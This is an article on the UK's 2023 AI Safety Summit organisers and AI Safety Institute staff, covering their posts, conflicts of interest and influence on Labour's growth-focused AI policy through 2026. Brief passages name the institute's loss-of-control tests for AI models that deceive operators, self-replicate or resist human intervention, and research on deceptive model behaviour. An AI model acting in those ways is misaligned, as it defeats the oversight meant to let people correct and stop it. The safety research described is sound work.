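# Summit-era advisers and officials in Labour's AI policy

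## The 2023 summit, the safety institute and the change of course under Labour

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A small group of advisers and officials organised it for Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and also set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Several of these summit-era people (anyone who worked on preparing the summit or founding the institute) kept official posts after Labour came to power, or later returned to them. They served under Keir Starmer from July 2024 and then under Andy Burnham from July 2026. Over the same years, the government's AI policy turned toward economic growth and national security. It is unclear whether the summit-era people softened this turn, helped supply the language for it, or had no effect on what ministers decided.

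### What the summit and the institute were for

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the summit's purpose was to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The government's objectives for the summit also covered the measures individual organisations should take and joint research on evaluating models. The countries attending agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, ten governments and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and backed cooperation on testing, as recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

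The institute opened that same day. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models, and it kept the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and its external advisory board, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Safety and adoption were separate jobs from the start. The taskforce had also looked for new uses of AI in public services, but Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that this work stayed behind in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute.

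The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its early tests were to cover four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons;
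- harm to society, such as bias and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's own safeguards;
- loss of control, the risk that AI systems act in ways that people can no longer oversee or stop. Testers would look for the ability to deceive operators, to self-replicate or to adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The institute's powers were modest from the start. It was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information voluntarily. The paper also placed security within the institute's scope alongside safety, and argued that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain. Later documents that pair safety with security, or present safety as an aid to adoption, therefore differ less from the 2023 position than they may appear to.

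### From frontier safety to growth and security

Sunak's government put frontier safety first, though it also talked about growth. The change under Labour was in order and emphasis, and it came in stages.

Labour won the July 2024 general election and Starmer became prime minister. In January 2025 his government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Starmer announced his resignation in June 2026 and Burnham succeeded him on 20 July. In *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, Lawless (2026) attributed Starmer's fall to mistakes that had eroded his standing with his party and the public.

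Four days later Burnham created the AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the similarly named Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Its remit was to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, became its chair and reports directly to the prime minister. The announcement also covered, in one sentence, the institute's move from DSIT, which the government abolished that year, to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10 (the prime minister's own office) with the core of the Cabinet Office.

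"A turn toward growth and security" is a fair description of Labour's AI policy from July 2024 to July 2026, but it fits the months after less well. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The same statement cited £500 million in the Budget for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

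### The kinds of post

What it means to stay on after a change of government depends mainly on whether someone is a civil servant, who serves whichever party is in office, or a special adviser, whom a minister chooses personally. Special advisers are formally temporary civil servants, but a 2010 law exempts them from the duties of objectivity and impartiality, so they can give party-political advice. They cannot authorise spending or manage officials other than fellow special advisers. According to the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution*, they can ask officials for papers and comment on advice to ministers, but may not suppress it.

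Departments normally hire civil servants by open competition, but they can appoint outsiders without one for up to two years when the work is urgent, short-term or highly specialised. The Institute for Government notes that the new Labour government used such exceptions in summer 2024 to appoint some people who might otherwise have become special advisers.

An unpaid expert adviser usually holds a direct ministerial appointment. Under the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the term should normally be less than 18 months, with an extension of up to 18 more. The adviser is not a civil servant and cannot exercise executive authority, although the advice can inform decisions. The government's May 2022 rules, which covered the summit period, also barred advisers from exercising executive authority.

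"Chair" can mean two different things. The chair of a public body such as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, holds a public appointment, often after open competition. The chair of a unit inside government may be a direct appointee. The Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?* gives the example of Kate Bingham, who chaired the vaccine taskforce in 2020. Hogarth's post at the safety institute looks closer to Bingham's. Members of advisory boards vary even more, from formal public appointees to outside experts who give their time without a defined relationship to government.

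The table sets out the terms of each post. It draws on those works, the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026), and the UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* for civil servants and *Ministerial Code* (October 2025 version).

| Post | Who appoints | Does it end with the government? | Private interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special adviser | The minister, with the prime minister's approval | Yes, when the minister leaves that office or straight after a general election, unless a minister reappoints them | Declares them in confidence to the department's top official; the department publishes relevant ones yearly |
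| Civil servant | The department, normally by open competition | No | Must declare outside interests and resolve conflicts |
| Unpaid expert adviser | A minister, after consulting No 10 | Not automatically, but a new minister can end it at any time | Declares them to the department, reports new jobs, and withdraws from matters where they have a financial interest |
| Advisory board member | Usually a minister, sometimes a senior official | Not automatically | Formal appointees follow a public code of conduct; informal members may have no written terms |
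| Chair of a public body | Usually a minister | Not automatically: Clifford chaired ARIA from 2022 to 2026, under both parties | The code of conduct for board members of public bodies |
| Minister | The prime minister | Yes | Declares own and close family's interests in writing; an independent adviser publishes a quarterly statement; the prime minister judges breaches |

The conflict-of-interest test for unpaid advisers seems to have loosened on paper. Under the UK government's 2025 *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments*, an appointment should go ahead only if a senior official was content that no actual conflict existed. Under the June 2026 guidance, the minister should be comfortable that any conflict "can be managed appropriately". The model letter of appointment still instructs the adviser to ensure that no conflict arises, so the practical difference may be small.

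Rules on later jobs are also uneven. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown servants* require the most senior civil servants, and special advisers of equivalent grade, to apply for advice before taking any new post in the two years after they leave. Its *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* impose a similar two-year duty. The 2026 guidance on unpaid advisers contains no equivalent, only a duty of confidentiality that continues after the appointment ends. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, urged the government to explore sanctions for breaches of the business appointment rules, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026).

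This affects how much to read into a career that spans two governments. Civil servants are expected to stay after an election, whereas someone has to choose to bring back a special adviser or to keep an unpaid adviser whom a new minister could dismiss without notice. Job titles don't always show which kind of appointment a person holds. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, yet she is not among the 159 special advisers whom the Cabinet Office listed as in post on 31 March 2026. The public record of direct appointments is also patchy. The government promised annual lists in July 2023 but had produced none when the Institute for Government wrote its explainer, some time after the 2024 election.

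### Three readings of the same careers

If summit-era advisers and officials moderated the change, frontier-risk work should have survived where they had a say, along with the staff, money and access to models that it needs. Before its move to the centre of government, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it was testing leading models before their release. But the institute's survival is weak evidence by itself, because a minister might have kept it for other reasons. A stronger test is whether work that these people ran or advised on fared better than comparable work they were not involved in.

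If they recast safety instead, the documents they wrote or signed should present it mainly as a way to get AI adopted or as a branch of national security. Some of the four original test areas should also disappear (bias and other social harms seem most likely to go), and companies should face few binding duties. This is hard to test because, as the founding paper shows, the institute relied on voluntary cooperation from its first day. An abandoned research area would be stronger evidence than a change of vocabulary, as would a recommendation against a legal duty that ministers were otherwise ready to impose.

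On the third reading, the individual advisers and officials made little difference, and decisions should follow ministers, budgets and pressure from other governments. Policy should then change when a new minister keeps the same adviser, but not when the same minister takes on a new adviser. The two changes of prime minister are of some use as a test, because AI does not seem to have caused either. But they are only two cases, and each brought new ministers, budgets and advisers within months.

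The first two readings can both be true. An official might describe loss-of-control research as security work to protect its budget. In that case, the recasting was the means of moderation. Whether that succeeded depends on what happened to the research under its new label. The answer may also differ from one decision to the next, and between an adviser on growth and a director of the institute.

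When a decision follows the appointment of someone from the summit era, the timing alone does not show that the appointee caused it, partly because ministers choose their advisers. A prime minister who already wants to do more about frontier risk will tend to appoint someone who agrees, and the decision will then follow the appointment without the adviser having changed anyone's mind.

Other causes also fall within the same few days. Burnham made his statement on 30 November 2026, one day after he received a letter from the institute's directors about the risks. One of the directors was Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read passages of the letter aloud to the committee, including one about companies using AI to build their next models (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI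 debate with Andy Burnham*).

But Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter arrived. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack, which Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, had helped produce a committee report on AI safety a fortnight earlier. Byrne also treated it as already known that Burnham would put AI at the centre of his G20 plans, so at least part of the commitment seems to predate the letter. Any of these could have prompted the statement. The Prime Minister's Office also mentions recent conversations with the institute, but their content is not public.

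Dates can rule out a person's influence if the decision was made before they arrived. Showing that someone did influence a decision requires evidence of what they asked for, ideally on a point where the minister had no other reason to agree, and of what the government then did.

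## Who ran the summit and the institute, and who was still there after the 2024 election

Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth, two technology investors from outside government, did much of the public speaking for Britain's AI safety effort in 2023. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI from No 10. Career civil servants and newly hired researchers built the organisation that became the institute.

### Who did what in 2023

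Clifford got involved first. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs people who want to start technology businesses, and in 2022 he became the first chair of ARIA. That summer the American investor Reid Hoffman, then on the board of OpenAI, showed him an early version of ChatGPT. Clarke (2025) reports in *Matt Clifford*, a profile for The Observer, that Clifford asked Hoffman whether any governments had seen it. None had, so Clifford used his ARIA contacts to arrange a meeting between OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman and Sunak, who became prime minister that autumn. According to several of Clarke's sources, the demonstration impressed Sunak, but he did not immediately understand its implications. When ChatGPT's public release set off a worldwide argument about AI, the government relied on Clifford for advice.

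In spring 2023 Clifford helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024). It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had the authority to make decisions quickly. Hogarth was appointed chair on 18 June. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual review of progress in AI since 2018. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce had an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He worked without pay, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

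In August Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as representatives to prepare the summit. Black had the diplomatic experience that Clifford lacked. He had been a deputy national security adviser and a "sherpa" (a leader's chief negotiator) for the G7 and G20, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*. He took the job while on leave from the civil service for a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. TIME reported that Clifford led the negotiations at the summit.

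On 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended, Clifford told MPs that Friday would be his last day and that he was returning to the private sector. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked why he would not work for the new institute, he replied that his shareholders were "patient, but not infinitely patient" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). But he did not leave completely. He had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board since at least early September, and the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates his seat on the institute's board from 3 November, five days before he spoke to the committee.

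De Zoete, the political link, was a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013. He then co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals, sold it in 2019, and became Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. The UK government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading Britain's whole AI strategy, including the summit and the founding of the institute. Other accounts attribute some of this work to Clifford and Hogarth, and it is hard to tell from outside how the three men divided it.

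Civil servants ran the organisation day to day. Oliver Ilott had arrived as the taskforce's director by September 2023. He came from the prime minister's private office, where he had led the domestic team, and had earlier worked on Brexit and on Covid strategy. In his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott. Nate Burnikell, the taskforce's head of safety, had also worked on the government's Covid response, and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. He had joined the civil service through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds.

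The researchers mostly came from universities and AI companies. When Hogarth arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to advise the technology secretary. Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research programme before the summit.

Jade Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on how to govern artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Before that she helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By May 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving and the Oxford professor Chris Summerfield had joined Gal as research directors. The technical team had by then grown to more than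 30. Hogarth gave these details in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

The security services were involved in the taskforce's work from the beginning, before the institute changed its name in 2025. Three of the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board held senior security posts: the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser, and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Clifford.

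### What they said about risk and growth

Clifford was interested in growth long before Labour took office. His career was in start-ups, and ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* mentions his ARIA appointment and his seat on a government advisory body that aimed to turn Britain into the "next Silicon Valley".

In the summer of 2023, however, the public heard Clifford talk mainly about the dangers of AI. In a TalkTV interview he called even the short-term risks "pretty scary" and said that people could already use AI to devise new bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks. Newspapers reported the interview as a prediction that AI could kill many people within two years. Clifford said those headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

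His evidence to MPs that November is a better guide to what he thought, because he had time to explain himself. He began by saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. He said that more investment reliably produced more capable models, but that nobody, including the developers, could predict what a given model would be able to do. By default, a very wide range of people would then have access to it.

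From this he drew two meanings of safety. The first was about what powerful systems can do, who gets access to them, and how governments should limit that access. The second was about whether a system does what its user intended. He argued that companies could not test for the worst threats by themselves because they lack the state's knowledge of cyber and biological weapons, and that they would also face commercial pressure to cut testing short.

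Later in the same hearing, the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher asked whether all this would stifle innovation. Clifford said that people had often asked him why an investor would emphasise safety over innovation, and that he told them "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI". His argument was roughly that the public will not accept AI it distrusts and small firms cannot afford to check the models they build on, so the government should scrutinise the few companies that make the most powerful models and leave everyone else alone. He praised Sunak's policy paper on AI regulation for telling those other firms, in effect, to "go to the races".

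This testimony is already an argument for growth, but it differs from a pure growth agenda because testing comes first and adoption depends on it. Comparisons of Clifford's later work for Labour with his 2023 position should start from this testimony, not from the headlines about two years to live.

When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether biased AI was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was. He described a demonstration by institute staff at the summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the person asking was working class. But he also said the summit had left some disputes open, including whether bias and unequal economic effects belong under "safety".

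Hogarth's public position moved further than Clifford's. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he published a Financial Times essay about the race to build what he called "God-like AI". He warned that it could escape human control or understanding and might bring about the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' summary of the essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted companies to slow down, cooperate, spend more on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and accept some government oversight. He was then an investor in more than 50 AI companies, by TIME's count.

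By September he was telling TIME that the taskforce would put near-term risks first. His examples, both security problems, were AI coding tools that could also help attackers and AI that makes dangerous pathogens easier to design. He changed emphasis within three months of taking office, under the government that had hired him to work on frontier safety, so Labour cannot have caused the change.

The older worry that humans could lose control of AI remained. In his second progress report, also published as the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth announced a partnership with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, to understand this risk. Loss of control was also one of the four subjects his team demonstrated at the summit.

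In May 2024, less than two months before the election, Hogarth again set out the reasoning behind the institute. His list of principles began with AI as "a huge economic opportunity" for Britain, then covered investment in computing power, the harm that premature or overly broad regulation can do to innovation, and, fourth, risk. On its own, the list could be mistaken for one written in 2025. But Hogarth was writing as a government appointee and presented these points as the government's strategy, so they are only modest evidence of his own beliefs. Ministers had talked in similar terms when they appointed him. Sunak spoke of growing the economy and improving public services, and Chloe Smith, technology secretary at the time, said the taskforce would help to "deliver growth".

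Leung had written mostly about rules and testing. GovAI's *Jade Leung* features two papers she worked on. *Frontier AI Regulation* is about managing public safety risks from the most capable models, and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* is about testing models for dangerous abilities, which is close to the institute's job. She took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI. In TIME's *Jade Leung*, she explained that a public body that represents people should decide how to govern AI, rather than the companies developing it. *Frontier AI Regulation* does acknowledge AI's "tremendous benefits", but economic growth was not a theme of hers in the way it was for Clifford.

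So growth was not a new concern for Clifford, and by 2024 it was at least part of Hogarth's official message. It would be more of a change for Leung. This weakens the claim that summit-era people recast safety under Labour by adopting the language of growth to please new ministers. They may still have recast it by giving more weight to an argument they already held, once ministers wanted to hear it.

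### The 2023 criticism and the replies

Just before the summit, The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, accused the taskforce of being "riddled with conflicts of interest". Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) went through the taskforce member by member, and Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) brought the findings to a wider audience. The Citizens said members had financial and personal ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. It argued that these ties explained why the summit concentrated on far-off catastrophe instead of present harms such as bias, disinformation and monopoly.

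The individual findings differ a good deal in strength:

- Entrepreneur First, Clifford's company, had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors who included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind. Clifford was then dealing with DeepMind on the government's behalf.
- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became one of the taskforce's partners while he sat on its advisory board.
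- Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, and similar bodies had given Krueger about $2.3 million. Byline Times described this as money he received personally, though grants to an academic usually pay for a laboratory's research.
- Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

Christiano's tie to a partner organisation seems the most serious, because it connects a board member to a specific decision by the taskforce. Google's donations to a large university institute seem the least serious, because they don't obviously give Bengio a reason to exaggerate the dangers of Google's products.

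The Citizens missed some links that look at least as close. Leung came straight from OpenAI, whose models she would be testing, although Hogarth announced her arrival only on 30 October, the day Byline Times published its article. The AI company Faculty was also a partner of the taskforce by that date. Clifford held shares in Faculty when he took another government post in January 2025, and he had to agree to sell them. The UK government's register gives no purchase date, so he may not have owned them in 2023. The register also lists his investment in Plural Platform, apparently Hogarth's fund, and notes that one of his relatives was a scholar at GovAI and had been on secondment to DSIT. None of this is improper in itself, but the people involved were closely connected.

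The official reply was mostly about procedure. Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) or tools to make them safe. According to his first progress report, every appointment would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. Byline Times asked DSIT what that meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but got no answer.

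Clifford rejected the larger charge of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves, when he appeared before MPs. He said the summit had placed demands on a handful of very large firms and none on small ones. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official for digital technology, told the same hearing that press coverage had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about existential ones. The institute's demonstration on social class partly supports Mian, as does Hogarth's recruitment of Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, to work on AI's effects on society.

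Clifford's reply is persuasive about small firms but less persuasive about who had influence, because the demands on the large companies were light. He told Butler that the testing agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government was still negotiating formal access with the three leading developers. It had not asked for their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because it judged that its tests did not need them.

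In 2023, spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* mocked Clifford for the two-year warning and Sunak for fearing a technology that did not yet exist. Like The Citizens, the magazine thought the group exaggerated distant dangers, but it did not share the complaint that present harms needed more regulation.

The Citizens treated industry ties and effective altruism as a "combined influence", but the two would lead to different behaviour after 2024. People who mainly served AI companies and investors would likely have accepted, and perhaps welcomed, Labour's push for growth. People mainly committed to preventing catastrophe would likely have resisted it, or at least tried to protect the research on loss of control. The group's actions under Labour are therefore a better test of the 2023 criticism than its list of donors.

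### Who was still there after July 2024

The table covers eight people from the election of 4 July 2024 to the end of that year. It draws on biographies from the UK government and other official sources, Clifford's declared interests, the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* and the institute's publications. These publications include the review *Our First Year*, which Ilott and Leung signed as director and chief technology officer.

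| Person | Last summit-era post before the election | Type of post | By the end of 2024 | Why it did or did not end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the institute's advisory board | Advisory board member with outside business interests | Stayed, and also led a review for Labour from July to September | The seat did not depend on which party governed |
| Jonathan Black | Joint summit representative | Civil servant on leave, with a temporary brief | Had already left the role | The job ended with the summit in November 2023 |
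| Henry de Zoete | Prime minister's AI adviser | Personal adviser in No 10 | Left in July; joined an AI governance programme at Oxford | Sunak lost office |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the institute | Unpaid outside appointee | Stayed | New ministers could have replaced him but did not |
| Oliver Ilott | Director of the institute | Civil servant | Stayed | Civil servants serve any government |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of the institute | Institute official | Stayed | The post was not a political one |
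| Nate Burnikell | Senior manager at the institute | Civil servant | Stayed | Civil servants serve any government |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director of the institute | Scientist who also runs an Oxford laboratory | Stayed | The post was not a political one |

Most of this continuity needed no decision from Labour. The new ministers could presumably have replaced Hogarth with little political difficulty, but keeping a respected unpaid chair was also the easy option. Clifford is the only one of the eight whom Labour clearly sought out in 2024. It gave him the review of AI and growth within three weeks of the election, on top of the board seat he already had.

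Labour also inherited a funding commitment. Mian had told MPs in November 2023 that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. Labour was not bound by this promise, but closing the institute or cutting it sharply would have meant breaking a public commitment and dismantling a working team.

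De Zoete lost the most direct access to power. That spring he had been one of Britain's lead negotiators for the follow-up summit in Seoul. But he had a small role under Labour well before he returned to AI policy in March 2026. During 2024 and 2025 he sat on the health department's working group on data and technology for Labour's ten-year health plan.

Members of the committee asked in November 2023 whether Black would represent the prime minister at the later summits. Clifford said he believed that Black was returning to his Oxford fellowship, and Mian said that the department had not yet decided who would lead. By the spring of 2024, De Zoete, a political appointee, had taken over from Black, an experienced diplomat, and was handling the Seoul negotiations.

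According to the AI Security Institute, Hogarth was still its chair in the autumn of 2026, under his third prime minister, and de Zoete was by then its director. If Hogarth holds a direct ministerial appointment, he has served longer than the three years that the 2026 guidance sets as the normal maximum. Either ministers made an exception for him or his post has some other legal basis.

Ilott, one of the institute's founders, was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*. He became responsible for both the institute, which carried out safety testing, and the government's work on AI opportunities, its growth programme. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in the same month.

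The people with political authority over these officials in 2024 were all new, and none had organised the summit. Peter Kyle became technology secretary and Feryal Clark became the junior minister for AI. In No 10, Starmer's chief of staff was first Sue Gray and then, from October, Morgan McSweeney. In the journal Renewal, Shearer and Davies described Labour's language on AI in its first months as a mix of "bullish and deferential". As an example of the deference, they cited Kyle's view that government needed "a sense of humility". An official who wanted to defend frontier safety work that year had to persuade Kyle, and then Starmer and the Treasury.

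Patrick Vallance is a borderline case, but he is not counted here as one of the summit-era people because he stepped down as the government's chief scientific adviser in spring 2023, before Hogarth's appointment, and did not help to organise the summit. He had helped to set up the Vaccine Taskforce, on which Clifford and others modelled the AI one. In July 2024 Starmer made him science minister, in the same department as the institute, and in 2026 he became chair of Burnham's AI Taskforce. He knew the officials and the science from the Conservative years, but as a minister he had authority that none of the summit's organisers had. Policy that followed his wishes is therefore evidence of what a Labour minister could do, not of the influence of advisers who had stayed on from Bletchley.

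## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and Clifford's year as adviser, July 2024 to July 2025

Peter Kyle wanted AI to help the economy grow, and within three weeks of the election he hired Clifford to work out how. He announced in a statement on 26 July 2024 that Clifford would draw up a plan (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). In the same statement, Kyle repeated Labour's promise of a law on the most powerful AI models, which would also give the institute a permanent legal footing. So before Clifford drafted anything, ministers had assigned him growth and left the law with DSIT.

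### The commission and the wait for publication

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) sets out very short terms of reference. Clifford had to consider how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, and how AI could raise productivity, help with the government's five "missions" (its main policy goals) and improve people's dealings with the state. He also had to consider what adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and "regulatory reforms". The word "safety" does not appear in the terms. Clifford reported to Kyle, and DSIT officials helped him prepare the plan and deal with any conflicts of interest.

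Kyle also announced an AI Opportunities Unit inside DSIT to carry out the forthcoming recommendations. Ministers justified the exercise with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year. In the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, Clifford said that Britain was ahead in many areas but could "do even better".

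Clifford was lead reviewer from 22 July to 3 September 2024, according to the UK government register of his interests. He had about six weeks, mostly in August, for a review that ranged from electricity supply to visas.

Much of the consultation took place in roundtables. In a written answer to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) listed civil society, academics, investors and industry among those who took part. In another answer, Clark said that the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to get new technologies to market faster, had also contributed. Clifford also interviewed business leaders in August. The plan draws on those interviews for its claims that AI assistants save employees up to 20% of their time and that AI drafting cuts the time needed to produce final documents in professional services by 20% to 80%. The footnotes name none of the interviewees,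 so it is hard to judge how reliable the figures are.

Clifford was due to deliver his recommendations in September. *UK plan for AI regulatory reform may yet be months away* (Hersey, 2024) reported that Kyle said on 31 October the plan was "landing in the coming weeks and months", and that some businesses were holding back AI investments until they could see it. On 10 December Feryal Clark, the AI minister, told a House of Lords committee that the work was complete but would not give a publication date. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, said she did not really understand the delay (Communications and Digital Committee, *Scaling up*, 2024). Chris Bryant, the minister for creative industries, said the government wanted to release the plan and two related consultations in a sensible order, so that each would get enough attention. On 2 January Vallance was still promising publication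 "soon" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The plan came out on 13 January 2025, more than four months after Clifford's post as reviewer ended.

Someone kept working on the text in the meantime. Most of the footnotes say the source was accessed on 15 October 2024, and one gives 3 December. Some of the web links in the printed version had passed through a DSIT official's email account. This may have been only reference checking. But in February 2025 the government received two written questions, one about whether DSIT had requested changes to the plan and one about whether it had edited it. Clark answered neither, replying to both in identical words that the plan was an independent report and that Clifford had regularly updated ministers before submitting it.

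According to Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading*, the plan first emerged with a foreword by Starmer, but one by Kyle had replaced it by the formal launch. Clifford wrote the plan in the first person and presumably agreed with everything he signed. But outsiders can't tell which passages ministers or officials asked him to add, soften or remove, so the text is limited evidence of his own priorities.

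### The 50 recommendations and the government's answer

*AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) grouped its advice under three goals: lay the foundations for AI, get people and organisations to use it, and secure a British stake in the companies that build it. It also set out four principles, none of which is about safety. Government should be on the side of innovators, become a good customer for AI, draw in private money and talent, and build on existing British strengths.

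The table sorts the recommendations by the headings in the printed version, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

| Subject | Recommendations | Count | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data centres | 1–6 | 6 | At least 20 times more public computing capacity for AI by 2030; "AI Growth Zones" with quicker planning approval and power supply |
| Data | 7–13 | 7 | A National Data Library that opens public data to researchers and companies |
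| Skills and talent | 14–22 | 9 | More AI graduates, a scholarship on the scale of the Rhodes, headhunting of leading researchers |
| Regulation, safety and assurance | 23–30 | 8 | Support for the institute; regulators that promote innovation; copyright reform |
| Government's own use of AI | 31–42 | 12 | Find promising uses, run quick pilots, then spread the ones that work |
| Links between the public and private sectors | 43–46 | 4 | Smarter purchasing; a shared "AI Knowledge Hub" |
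| Adoption by private companies | 47–49 | 3 | Industry "champions" and help for small firms |
| A British stake in frontier AI | 50 | 1 | A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that invests in and works with AI companies |

The government published its reply the same day, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). It agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations, though ministers have since said that they accepted all 50. The law firm Wiggin also gives the figure of 47 in *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*. The government partly agreed to two others, on a licensed set of British media for training AI and on visas for graduates of top foreign universities. For the remaining recommendation, on copyright, it held a consultation instead of giving an answer.

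The government also used "agree" for promises of very different strength. On computing power, it committed to a new supercomputer and named Culham in Oxfordshire as the site of the first growth zone, subject to a deal with a private partner. On data, it gave the same answer to six recommendations in a row, saying that DSIT would "explore" how to take them forward.

### What Clifford recommended on safety and regulators

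Recommendation 23 is the most important for the institute. Clifford asked the government to "continue to support and grow" it so that it could maintain and expand its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience to AI. He credited it with being the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release. He also wanted the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate such models, and said that preserving the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built up should be a top priority of any regulation.

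He did not say whether the rules should be binding. The institute depended on companies to share their models voluntarily, so "trust and collaboration" probably refers largely to the companies' goodwill. Ministers could read the sentence as support for a law guaranteeing the institute's access to models, or as a warning against any law that might make companies less cooperative.

The government promised more than Clifford had asked for. It said it would consult on legislation about the critical risks from the next generation of the most powerful models, and intended to make the institute a statutory body. But Kyle had announced both in July, so neither commitment came from the plan. The government was vaguer about the institute's funding, which it left to later spending reviews.

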